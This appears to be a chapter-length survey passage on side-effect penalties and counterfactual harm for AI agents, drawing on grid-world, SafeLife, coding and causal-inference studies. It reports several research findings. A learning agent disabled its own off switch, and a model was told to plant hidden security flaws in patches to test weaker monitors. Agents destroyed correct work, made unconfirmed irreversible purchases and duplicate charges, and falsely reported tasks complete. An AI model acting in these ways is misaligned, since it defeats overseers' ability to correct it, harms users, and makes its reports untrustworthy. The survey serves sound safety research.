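So far the baseline has been a single course of events, which is easy to compute in a deterministic grid world. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider a room where there is a 10% chance that a person will come in and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person was going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself the rest of the time. They conclude that the baseline has to be what would have happened on that particular occasion without the agent's action.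 In a simulator, one can find this by rerunning the world with the same random seed, which holds the noise variables fixed, but they don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to compare probabilities, because in a chaotic world almost anything can count as the agent's effect if the comparison is with a specific counterfactual. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, which changes the result of a very close election. The result matters a great deal, but many other small things could have changed it, and the AI couldn't have predicted which way its choice would swing the vote. Lindner and colleagues add that if ordinary movements change the weather, a penalty based on specific counterfactuals will be large for every action. The agent will then do nothing unless $\beta$ is small, in which case the penalty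 may fail to prevent real damage.

Comparing probabilities can miss an agent's effects, however. Suppose the agent always stops the person from knocking over the vase, but breaks it itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so comparing that probability alone gives a penalty of zero, although the agent caused every break. Recording whether the person came in would reveal the difference. A specific counterfactual is the better comparison for vases and reservoirs, because a designer can record most of the outside events that matter. Tiny disturbances in weather and elections grow beyond anyone's ability to trace them, so a penalty can reasonably count only the agent's changes to probabilities in those cases.

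## Do side-effect penalties work for capable agents?

Relative reachability requires an estimate of how hard it is to get from each state to every other. A designer can compute this for a grid world with a few dozen states, but not for a world with billions. Researchers therefore looked for penalties that an agent could learn from experience, and one of these worked fairly well in a large simulated game. There is much less evidence for agents built on language models. Most of it concerns how often they do damage, and little of it tests a penalty.

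### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. They then penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. For each auxiliary goal $i$, the agent learns a Q-value, $Q_i(s,a)$. This is the discounted reward it could earn for that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and did its best from then on. With $\varnothing$ for no action, the penalty is

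$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

They divide this by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ to express it as a share of everything the agent could achieve by waiting, then multiply by the weight $\beta$.

Suppose a vase stands between a robot and a window. The robot has two auxiliary goals: to put the vase on a shelf and to reach the window. Each is worth 1 on completion, multiplied by 0.9 for every step taken. The table shows the steps needed, including the current one, and the resulting Q-values.

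| Action now | Vase on shelf | Reach window | Penalty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 steps, 0.531 | 4 steps, 0.656 | 0 | 0% |
| Step aside | 7 steps, 0.478 | 5 steps, 0.590 | 0.119 | 10% |
| Walk through the vase | Impossible, 0 | 3 steps, 0.729 | 0.604 | 51% |

With $\beta = 0.67$, the paper's default, the robot loses 0.07 points for stepping aside and 0.34 for breaking the vase. If we count only this step, the shortcut would have to earn an extra 0.27 points to be worthwhile.

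The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also applies when the robot gets closer to the window. As with relative reachability, counting gains gives an agent a reason not to disable its off switch.

The method passed tests in five grid worlds, including versions of Box and Vase, when the agent could simulate nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a simulator disabled its off switch because it compared acting now with waiting only one step. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the two options looked nearly the same.

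The auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about vases or people. In the version of Box tested, five were enough. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary abilities protects many others.

### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore proposed giving the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable. The bonus for each possible task shrinks as the task gets harder to complete.

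To remove the incentive to interfere, they imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state $s'$ while the real one starts from $s$. The bonus for task $i$ arrives only when both have finished:

$$V_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of steps each needs. The real agent therefore gains nothing by taking the sushi off the belt.

The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls by taking the fastest route.

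| Bonus | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method caused no damage wherever it could run, but it could not run with three or more boxes. The neural network could run with three, but about a third of the damage remained.

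### A larger game

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn nothing, and many fall apart if the agent disturbs them. Its creators, Wainwright and Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that penalties such as relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

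Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward. It spent another 3.9 million learning the real task, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

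The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there after the same number of steps without the agent. The simulator can run both cases, so the score leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. The table compares the agent with an ordinary learner that had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of ordinary learner's |
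| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of ordinary learner's | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty limited side effects well, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, as one would expect when the baseline is the starting state and the world keeps changing.

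These are good results for a method that was given no information about green cells, but nobody has fully explained them. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, yet in SafeLife using four or eight worked less well than using one. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects increased but stayed below the ordinary learner's.

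### Replacing the fixed weight with a target

Nobody can compute Q-values for an agent that edits software or answers email. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, Overman and Bayati replace them with scores from any source, such as smaller language models that rate each proposed action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \beta_t \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|,$$

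where $U$ is the agent's own rating, $q_i$ are the overseers' scores and $a_0$ is a default action that the designer considers safe. The weight changes after every action:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so the weight holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

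The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $t+1$ actions, total harm exceeds $\alpha(t+1)$ by $(\beta_{t+1}-\beta_0)/\eta$. Above some weight $\bar\beta$ the agent always chooses the default, which by assumption does no harm, so the weight can never rise more than one adjustment past $\bar\beta$. The average harm is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\beta-\beta_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

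and the second term shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps acting. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It limits only the long-run average, however, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

The method also needs someone to decide after each action whether it caused harm, which raises the attribution problem again. Suppose a website fails on 10% of days whatever the agent does, and the controller counts every failure against a target of 5%. The weight will keep rising until the agent always chooses the default, but the website will still fail on 10% of days.

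In the main experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. For about half the issues, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten calls, each of which included the patch and four random files from the project. The default was the quickest patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

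| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller kept close to its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Choosing the thorough patch on a random 9% of issues and the quickest patch on the rest would give 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of issues. At every target the paper reports, the method solves between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points more issues than this kind of random selection, or one to four issues out of 300. The experiment is good evidence that the weight adjusts itself properly, but only weak evidence that these overseers could tell a flawed patch from a sound one.

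A second experiment used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray. The agent committed avoidable violations on 21.5% of steps without a penalty and on 10.9% with a target of 10%. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%. It probably exceeded the target because 100 steps were too few for the second term to fade.

### Measuring damage by language-model agents

To measure side effects outside a game, a researcher has to know that the damage wasn't there before. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 computing tasks. A run counts only if it first reaches a state that passes a fixed series of checks. The agent then receives a false claim, through a message, a file or a colleague, that the finished work caused some later problem. It can't reach the systems that hold the facts needed to test the claim, so it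 should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Afterwards the researchers rerun the same checks and count the failures.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement certificate and that the site needed the setting for encrypted connections, but deleted the setting anyway. In the replay, all 60 test connections succeeded with the setting in place and all 60 failed without it.

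Across 14 models, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models did less damage overall, but a larger share of that damage came after they had found and cited the evidence supporting the existing work.

Because the work was correct beforehand and the replay is deterministic, we can attribute the damage to the agent's changes with unusual confidence. Measuring how much of the damage the accusation caused would require comparing these runs with others in which the agent received a harmless follow-up message.

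Mao, Qian and colleagues also tried three safeguards on two of the models. Without a safeguard, the agent did damage in 42% of runs. A written rule that the agent must have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13%. Software that blocked irreversible commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again reduced it to 12%, and a version that intervened only when the conversation showed signs of trouble reduced it to 11%. These safeguards are closer to prohibitions than to penalties, since a larger benefit can't outweigh them. The test was also easy because leaving the work alone was always right, so a fair test would need to include some true accusations.

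A simpler approach is to label each tool with what it does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026) sorts tools into those that only compute, those that read, those that make correctable changes and those with irreversible effects. In 498 office tasks, the small open model Qwen3-4B deleted items, sent messages or took other irreversible actions without confirmation 94 times. Fine-tuning on correct examples almost eliminated this. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, however, the fine-tuned model made 24 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, compared with 7 before training. According to the paper, the model had tied the habit of asking to particular tool names.

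### When the agent doesn't know what it has done

A side-effect penalty compares taking an action with doing nothing, which assumes that the agent knows what has already happened. Li tested that assumption in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), using nine models and 25,930 simulated episodes. The agents had to charge customers, send emails and start software deployments, each exactly once, while the connection to the service sometimes failed.

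When the service carried out a request and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the first request arrived. When the network delivered a request twice and the agent saw no error, the action happened twice in 74% of episodes. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an auditor can't rely on these reports.

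Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how late they can be. A charge may have failed for good or may still go through tomorrow, and the two cases look identical today. To finish its task in the first case, the agent must eventually try again, but if it does so today in the second case, it will charge the customer twice. After a failed connection, "no action" may therefore lead to one charge or none, and the agent can't tell which baseline applies.

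Engineers can remove much of this uncertainty with an idempotency key, a label that makes a service carry out a request only once, however often it arrives. With a key, retrying leads to one charge whether or not the first attempt succeeded. When every service accepted keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt. A key prevents a second charge but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. In the crash tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a system also had to check with the outside service to establish what had happened.

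Switching an agent off doesn't produce inaction either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where one worker loses its connection and another takes over its job. Stopping the first worker doesn't cancel a request it has already sent, so both may act.

The baseline is also unclear when other people or programs continue the work. Suppose an agent reviews software updates, and a publishing system releases any update that nobody has objected to by five o'clock. If "no action" means the agent stays silent, a faulty update goes out in the baseline, so the agent is penalized heavily for blocking it and not at all for approving it. If "no action" means the work stops until a human reviewer steps in, the penalties are reversed. A designer can't choose between these baselines without knowing the rest of the workflow, including deadlines, automatic retries and who takes over.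 A penalty on one agent may also miss effects the agent causes through other people or programs.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that every baseline is a prediction, so a penalty is only as accurate as the agent's model of the world. Attainable utility preservation partly avoids this, since the SafeLife agent learned its Q-values from experience rather than by simulating the future. But such an agent can miss delayed effects, as the off-switch test showed, and Turner and colleagues warn that its Q-values may not reflect effects far from the agent. Software agents have an advantage because a developer can copy a workspace and see what happens without the agent's change, though the copy won't include customers or other companies' servers.

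Another objection is that the penalty's weight needs tuning. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. With a weight of $\beta$, it therefore earned $1-\beta$ for finishing, and it never finished when $\beta$ was above 1. In SafeLife, which used a differently scaled penalty, a weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious and higher weights stopped it from moving.

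For the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight at which the agent could still complete its task. This rule improves on their 2018 procedure because it doesn't require access to the designer's true objective. However, if the only way to complete a task does serious damage, the rule lowers the weight until the agent does the damage. Overman and Bayati's controller responds to harm directly, but it can learn only from harm that has already happened.

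The most serious objection is that a low-impact outcome isn't necessarily a good one. An agent that never acts has no side effects but is useless, and a one-line code change may introduce a hidden security flaw. Turner and colleagues reply that they expect designers to make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. They intend the penalty to keep the world in a condition where those corrections still help, not to define good behaviour.

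That is a good answer for a robot that might wreck a factory's equipment, but it is less convincing for harm that leaves the agent's own abilities intact. A flood in the town hardly changes what the AI at the dam can do with its gate, so auxiliary goals about the gate and the reservoir could fail to reflect it. Adding a goal of keeping the town dry would reflect the flood, but the designer would have to know in advance to worry about that harm.

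## Would the harm have happened without the AI?

An average effect doesn't show whether the AI caused a particular flood, which is what the people whose houses are under water want to know. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this limitation with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

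We can tell the treatments apart only by asking what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. In Richens and colleagues' model, the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of natural recovery, so half of the patients the risky treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would otherwise have lived.

| Treatment | Lives, but would have died untreated | Dies, but would have lived untreated | Gain in survival |
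|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Risky | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing a person's utility $U$, a number for how well off they are, with the utility they would have had under a default action $\bar{a}$. If action $a$ in circumstances $x$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

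The sum runs over everything that might have happened to this same person under the default action, given what did happen. The maximum means that a case counts as harm only if the default would have been better. Benefit, $b$, is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. For any one person, benefit minus harm is simply the change in utility, so averaging over people gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar{a},x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x].$$

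An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the gentle treatment, because benefit minus harm is the same for both treatments (0.3 − 0 = 0.4 − 0.1). Richens and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $h$ is the harm, and any positive $\lambda$ favours the gentle treatment.

The same adjustment stops an agent from treating bad luck as harm it caused. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If the designer penalises variance, the assistant either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty. It never makes the trade, even though the trade can't hurt Alice, because the penalty applies to the market's ups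 and downs, which affect every option that leaves her invested. With a penalty on counterfactual harm, the assistant makes the trade once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment. Training the agent to treat deaths after the risky treatment as worse than other deaths would therefore fail in some environments. Suppose the allergy came to affect only patients who would have died anyway. The risky treatment would then do no harm, but its survival rate would still be 80%, so an agent that learns only from outcomes couldn't detect the change.

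They also calculated doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a model fitted to randomised trials. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. The lower dose reduced the improvement in symptoms by 2% and the expected harm by 90%, but the harm was already tiny. The model's parameters imply an average improvement of 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, so the lower dose gives up 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm. The model also assumes that the unexplained part of each patient's result would have been the same at any dose, which no trial of this kind can check.

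### Was the open gate necessary for the flood?

Suppose the town floods on a day when the gate is open. If a flood counts as a loss of 1 and the default is a closed gate, the harm formula reduces to the probability of necessity,

$$PN = P(F_{\text{closed}} = 0 \mid A = \text{open},\, F = 1),$$

where $F_{\text{closed}}$ is 1 if the town would have flooded that day with the gate closed and 0 if it would have stayed dry. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much data can reveal about this number. Let $p_1$ be the flood rate with the gate open and $p_0$ the rate with it closed. Without confounding,

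$$\frac{\max\{0,\; p_1-p_0\}}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min\{p_1,\; 1-p_0\}}{p_1}.$$

If opening the gate raises the flood rate, a closed gate would have prevented at least the additional floods, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because a day that floods only with the gate open must flood when the gate is open and stay dry when it is closed.

In light rain, $p_1$ is 2% and $p_0$ is zero, so both bounds equal 1. The town never floods in light rain with the gate closed, so the open gate was necessary for the flood. In heavy rain, $p_1$ is 30% and $p_0$ is 50%, so the bounds are 0 and 1. The table shows two rivers that fit the heavy-rain records exactly.

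| Share of heavy-rain days on which the town | River A | River B |
|---|---|---|
| Floods whatever the gate does | 30% | 0% |
| Floods only if the gate is open | 0% | 30% |
| Floods only if the gate is closed | 20% | 50% |
| Stays dry whatever the gate does | 50% | 20% |
| **Probability of necessity, gate open** | **0%** | **100%** |

Opening the gate lowers the flood rate by 20 points on both rivers, but it never causes a flood on river A and causes every flood that follows it on river B. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses the term "fraction negatively affected" for the share of cases that an action makes worse, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar harm rate for each state an agent may be in. For opening the gate in heavy rain, the fraction negatively affected is zero on river A and 30% on river B.

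Tian and Pearl report that courts have often accepted a relative risk above 2 as a criterion of legal responsibility. The relative risk is $p_1/p_0$, and when it exceeds 1, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is $1 - p_0/p_1$. A relative risk above 2 so guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, provided there is no confounding. The rule is hard on claimants, since a relative risk of 1.5 guarantees a probability of only 33% but is compatible with a much higher one.

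Ignoring confounding can also make the rule far too easy to satisfy. The relative risk in the dam's full log is about 16, so a court that ignored the rain would put the probability that the gate was necessary for an open-gate flood at 94% or more. With the rain included, we know only that the gate was certainly necessary for the 16 of the 556 open-gate floods that happened in light rain. The other 540 might or might not have happened with the gate closed, so the probability that the gate was necessary for a randomly chosen open-gate flood is anywhere between 3% and 100%.

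### Evidence that narrows the range

Recording the rain raised the lower bound from zero to 3%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds of this kind from measured covariates. The best measurement separates the days when the gate matters from the days when it doesn't. The debris readings described earlier do this, and in that example they would show that the AI caused none of the heavy-rain floods that happened with the gate open.

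Knowledge of the mechanism can also rule out possibilities. If engineers can show that opening the gate in heavy rain never floods a town that would otherwise have stayed dry, river B is impossible and the probability of necessity is zero. Tian and Pearl call this sort of assumption monotonicity, meaning that the action can change the outcome in only one direction. Data can refute the assumption but not prove it. For example, the flood rate is lower when the gate is open, which refutes the claim that opening it in heavy rain can cause floods but never prevent them.

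Combining an experiment with ordinary records sometimes helps more than either alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who refused it. The refusers' deaths alone amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. This means none of the drug's users would have died without it, so the drug was necessary for every death among them.

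The result is correct but fragile. If 15 in 1,000 trial patients had died without the drug, instead of 14, the lower bound would have dropped from 100% to zero. The method works because patients' choices reflect something about their health that the trial didn't record. It can't help at the dam, where the AI's only information about the river is the day's rain.

Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove a single formula that extends these bounds to actions and outcomes with any finite number of values. Their bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds for analysts who know part of the causal structure. An investigator who can replay the case in a simulator with the same random numbers doesn't need bounds.

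### Choosing the default action

So far, the default has been a closed gate. Suppose the AI keeps the gate closed in heavy rain and the town floods. If the default is an open gate, the bounds on the probability that the AI's choice was necessary for the flood are 40% and 100%. If the default is a closed gate, the AI counts as having done no harm, so a harmful default can excuse the AI here, as it can in a side-effect penalty.

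Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, raise this objection against Richens and colleagues. A doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness would have. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives no harm, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct. We should compare the drug with no drug to find out whether it hurt the patient, and compare the doctor's actions with the guidelines to find out whether the doctor was negligent. This is a good reply, but the two sides in a dispute may want different comparisons.

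Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which a hospital uses an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall. The AI misses one patient's operable tumour, which a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the AI with the doctor, while the hospital compares this death with other results of the same policy, which it considers the best one available. The hospital's comparison supports its decision to buy the system but doesn't address what happened to this patient.

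Failing to help someone raises a similar difficulty. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, yet few people would say that she harmed him. For Richens and colleagues, the default here is that Alice keeps her clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over. Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, while in much of Europe the same customer only fails to benefit him. Under both approaches, whether someone was harmed depends on what one person owes another, which no causal model contains. An AI hired to protect a town is like the clerk, because the residents can expect it to operate the gate competently.

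Investigators should keep to whichever default they choose. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows what can go wrong if they change it, using three invented options for latent tuberculosis and outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
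| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet the same rule ranks weak antibiotics below no treatment, where the doctor started.

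Sawant and Stensrud conclude that we should compare average utilities, which are 3.5 for all three options and can never rank options in a circle. But average utility also can't distinguish the gentle treatment from the risky one. A less drastic solution is to measure every option against the same default and count the size of each loss, as Richens and colleagues do. Each option then gets a single score, so the ranking can't form a circle.

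### When something else was about to do the damage

Suppose the AI opens the gate at noon and the water fills a cellar. At one o'clock a water main bursts next door, and it would have filled the cellar anyway. By the but-for test, opening the gate made no difference to whether the cellar flooded that day, yet the water in the cellar came from the river through the gate. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there.

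Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of actual causation for such cases, and Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's later modification. It requires first that the action and the outcome both occurred. Second, switching the action to the alternative must change the outcome when some set of other variables, possibly empty, is held at its actual values. If the set is empty, this condition is the but-for test. Finally, the cause must contain nothing superfluous.

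For the cellar, let $G$ be 1 if river water from the gate fills it, $B$ be 1 if the main bursts, and $M$ be 1 if water from the main fills it. Then

$$M = B \wedge \neg G, \qquad F = G \vee M,$$

so the main fills the cellar only if the river hasn't already done so, and the cellar floods ($F=1$) if either does. In fact $G=1$, $B=1$ and $M=0$. If we close the gate and let everything else follow, $M$ becomes 1 and the cellar still floods. If we close the gate but hold $M$ at its actual value of zero, the cellar stays dry. Opening the gate is therefore an actual cause of the flood.

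Beckers and colleagues base their account of harm on this definition. An action harms a person if it leaves them below the default utility and is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would also not in fact have left them worse off.

They apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the other car in eight seconds, but its designers allow drivers ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. If we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. But it didn't strictly harm him, because in reality the alternative was a worse crash. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him and that he could have steered round the obstacle.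 If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

Richens and colleagues object that defining harm through actual causation classifies harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is no rescue. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's decision counts as an actual cause of his death. It also counts as strict harm, because attempting the rescue would not have led to a worse outcome.

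In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues measure harm against the best result any available alternative would have produced. Richens and colleagues point out that this makes even the gentle treatment harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived the risky one. In their model, each treatment harms 16% of patients by this measure, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

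For preemption, Richens and colleagues instead calculate harm along chosen causal paths. In the cellar example, they would count the gate's direct effect and ignore its effect on whether the main could do the damage. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who may choose the paths can tailor the verdict. The criticism is fair, but an example from Richens and colleagues suggests that some choice is unavoidable. In one case, a thief steals $1 from a man and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, a sniper shoots a prisoner to spare him a slow death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, yet most people would say the thief did harm, and many would say the sniper did not.

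An investigator can avoid some of this argument by reporting both that the gate filled the cellar and that the cellar would have been full by evening anyway. The first finding helps determine who did the damage, and the second helps determine how much the owner lost because of it.

### Systems that advise people

When an AI advises a doctor, the counterfactual is what the doctor would have decided alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a shortlist of answers and require them to choose from it. Such a system does harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the system. The paper shows how to estimate the rate of harm before anyone uses the system, from records of people working without it.

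Suppose people have classified 1,000 images alone, and a developer then runs the system on the same images. The numbers are invented.

| | Shortlist contains the right answer | Shortlist omits the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 750 | 20 |
| Person wrong alone | 220 | 10 |

In the 20 cases at the top right, the system would have forced a mistake, so it does harm in at least 2% of cases. If a shorter list that still contains the right answer never misleads anyone who would have been right alone, the rate is exactly 2%. No experiment can verify that assumption, because it is about how the same person would answer both with and without the system. Experimenters can test a weaker assumption, that such a list doesn't lower the success rate for any image. Under the weaker assumption, the left-hand column could contain up to 220 mistakes, all in cases that people would have got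 right alone. Adding the 20 forced mistakes gives an upper bound of 24%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between their bounds was often large in practice too.

The method was tested on 32,431 judgements by 145 people about blurred photographs. Under the stronger assumption, every system that removed any options did some harm. Capping harm at 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate systems. The same trade-off between accuracy and harm appeared in data from 2,751 people who had actually used one of the systems. All the evidence comes from one set of photographs, and the method treats every mistake as equally serious, which would not be acceptable in a hospital.

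The table can also help with a single mistake. If the shortlist omitted the right answer, the person could not have chosen it, so the probability of necessity is the chance that they would have been right on their own. That is 20 out of 30, or 67%, if nothing else distinguishes the case.

Developers also update their systems faster than anyone can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of earlier models to bound the average outcome under a new one. Its main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. It also assumes that people trust a more accurate model more, which improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The main assumption is false if two models in the trial disagreed about certain patients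 and those whose doctors saw the correct prediction did worse. Finding no such cases doesn't prove the assumption true. The bounds can help a hospital decide whether to install an update, but they can't show whether the update harmed a particular patient.

### How the law copes with missing proof

A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant's act was more likely than not a but-for cause of the harm, which means the probability of necessity must exceed 50%. A householder flooded on a light-rain day with the gate open can meet this standard using the flood rates alone. On a heavy-rain day, the rates are compatible with any probability of necessity, so the party with the burden of proof loses.

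The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, shifts part of that burden. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't negligent. The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but Article 10 requires a court to presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A court must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they can't prove is at least likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

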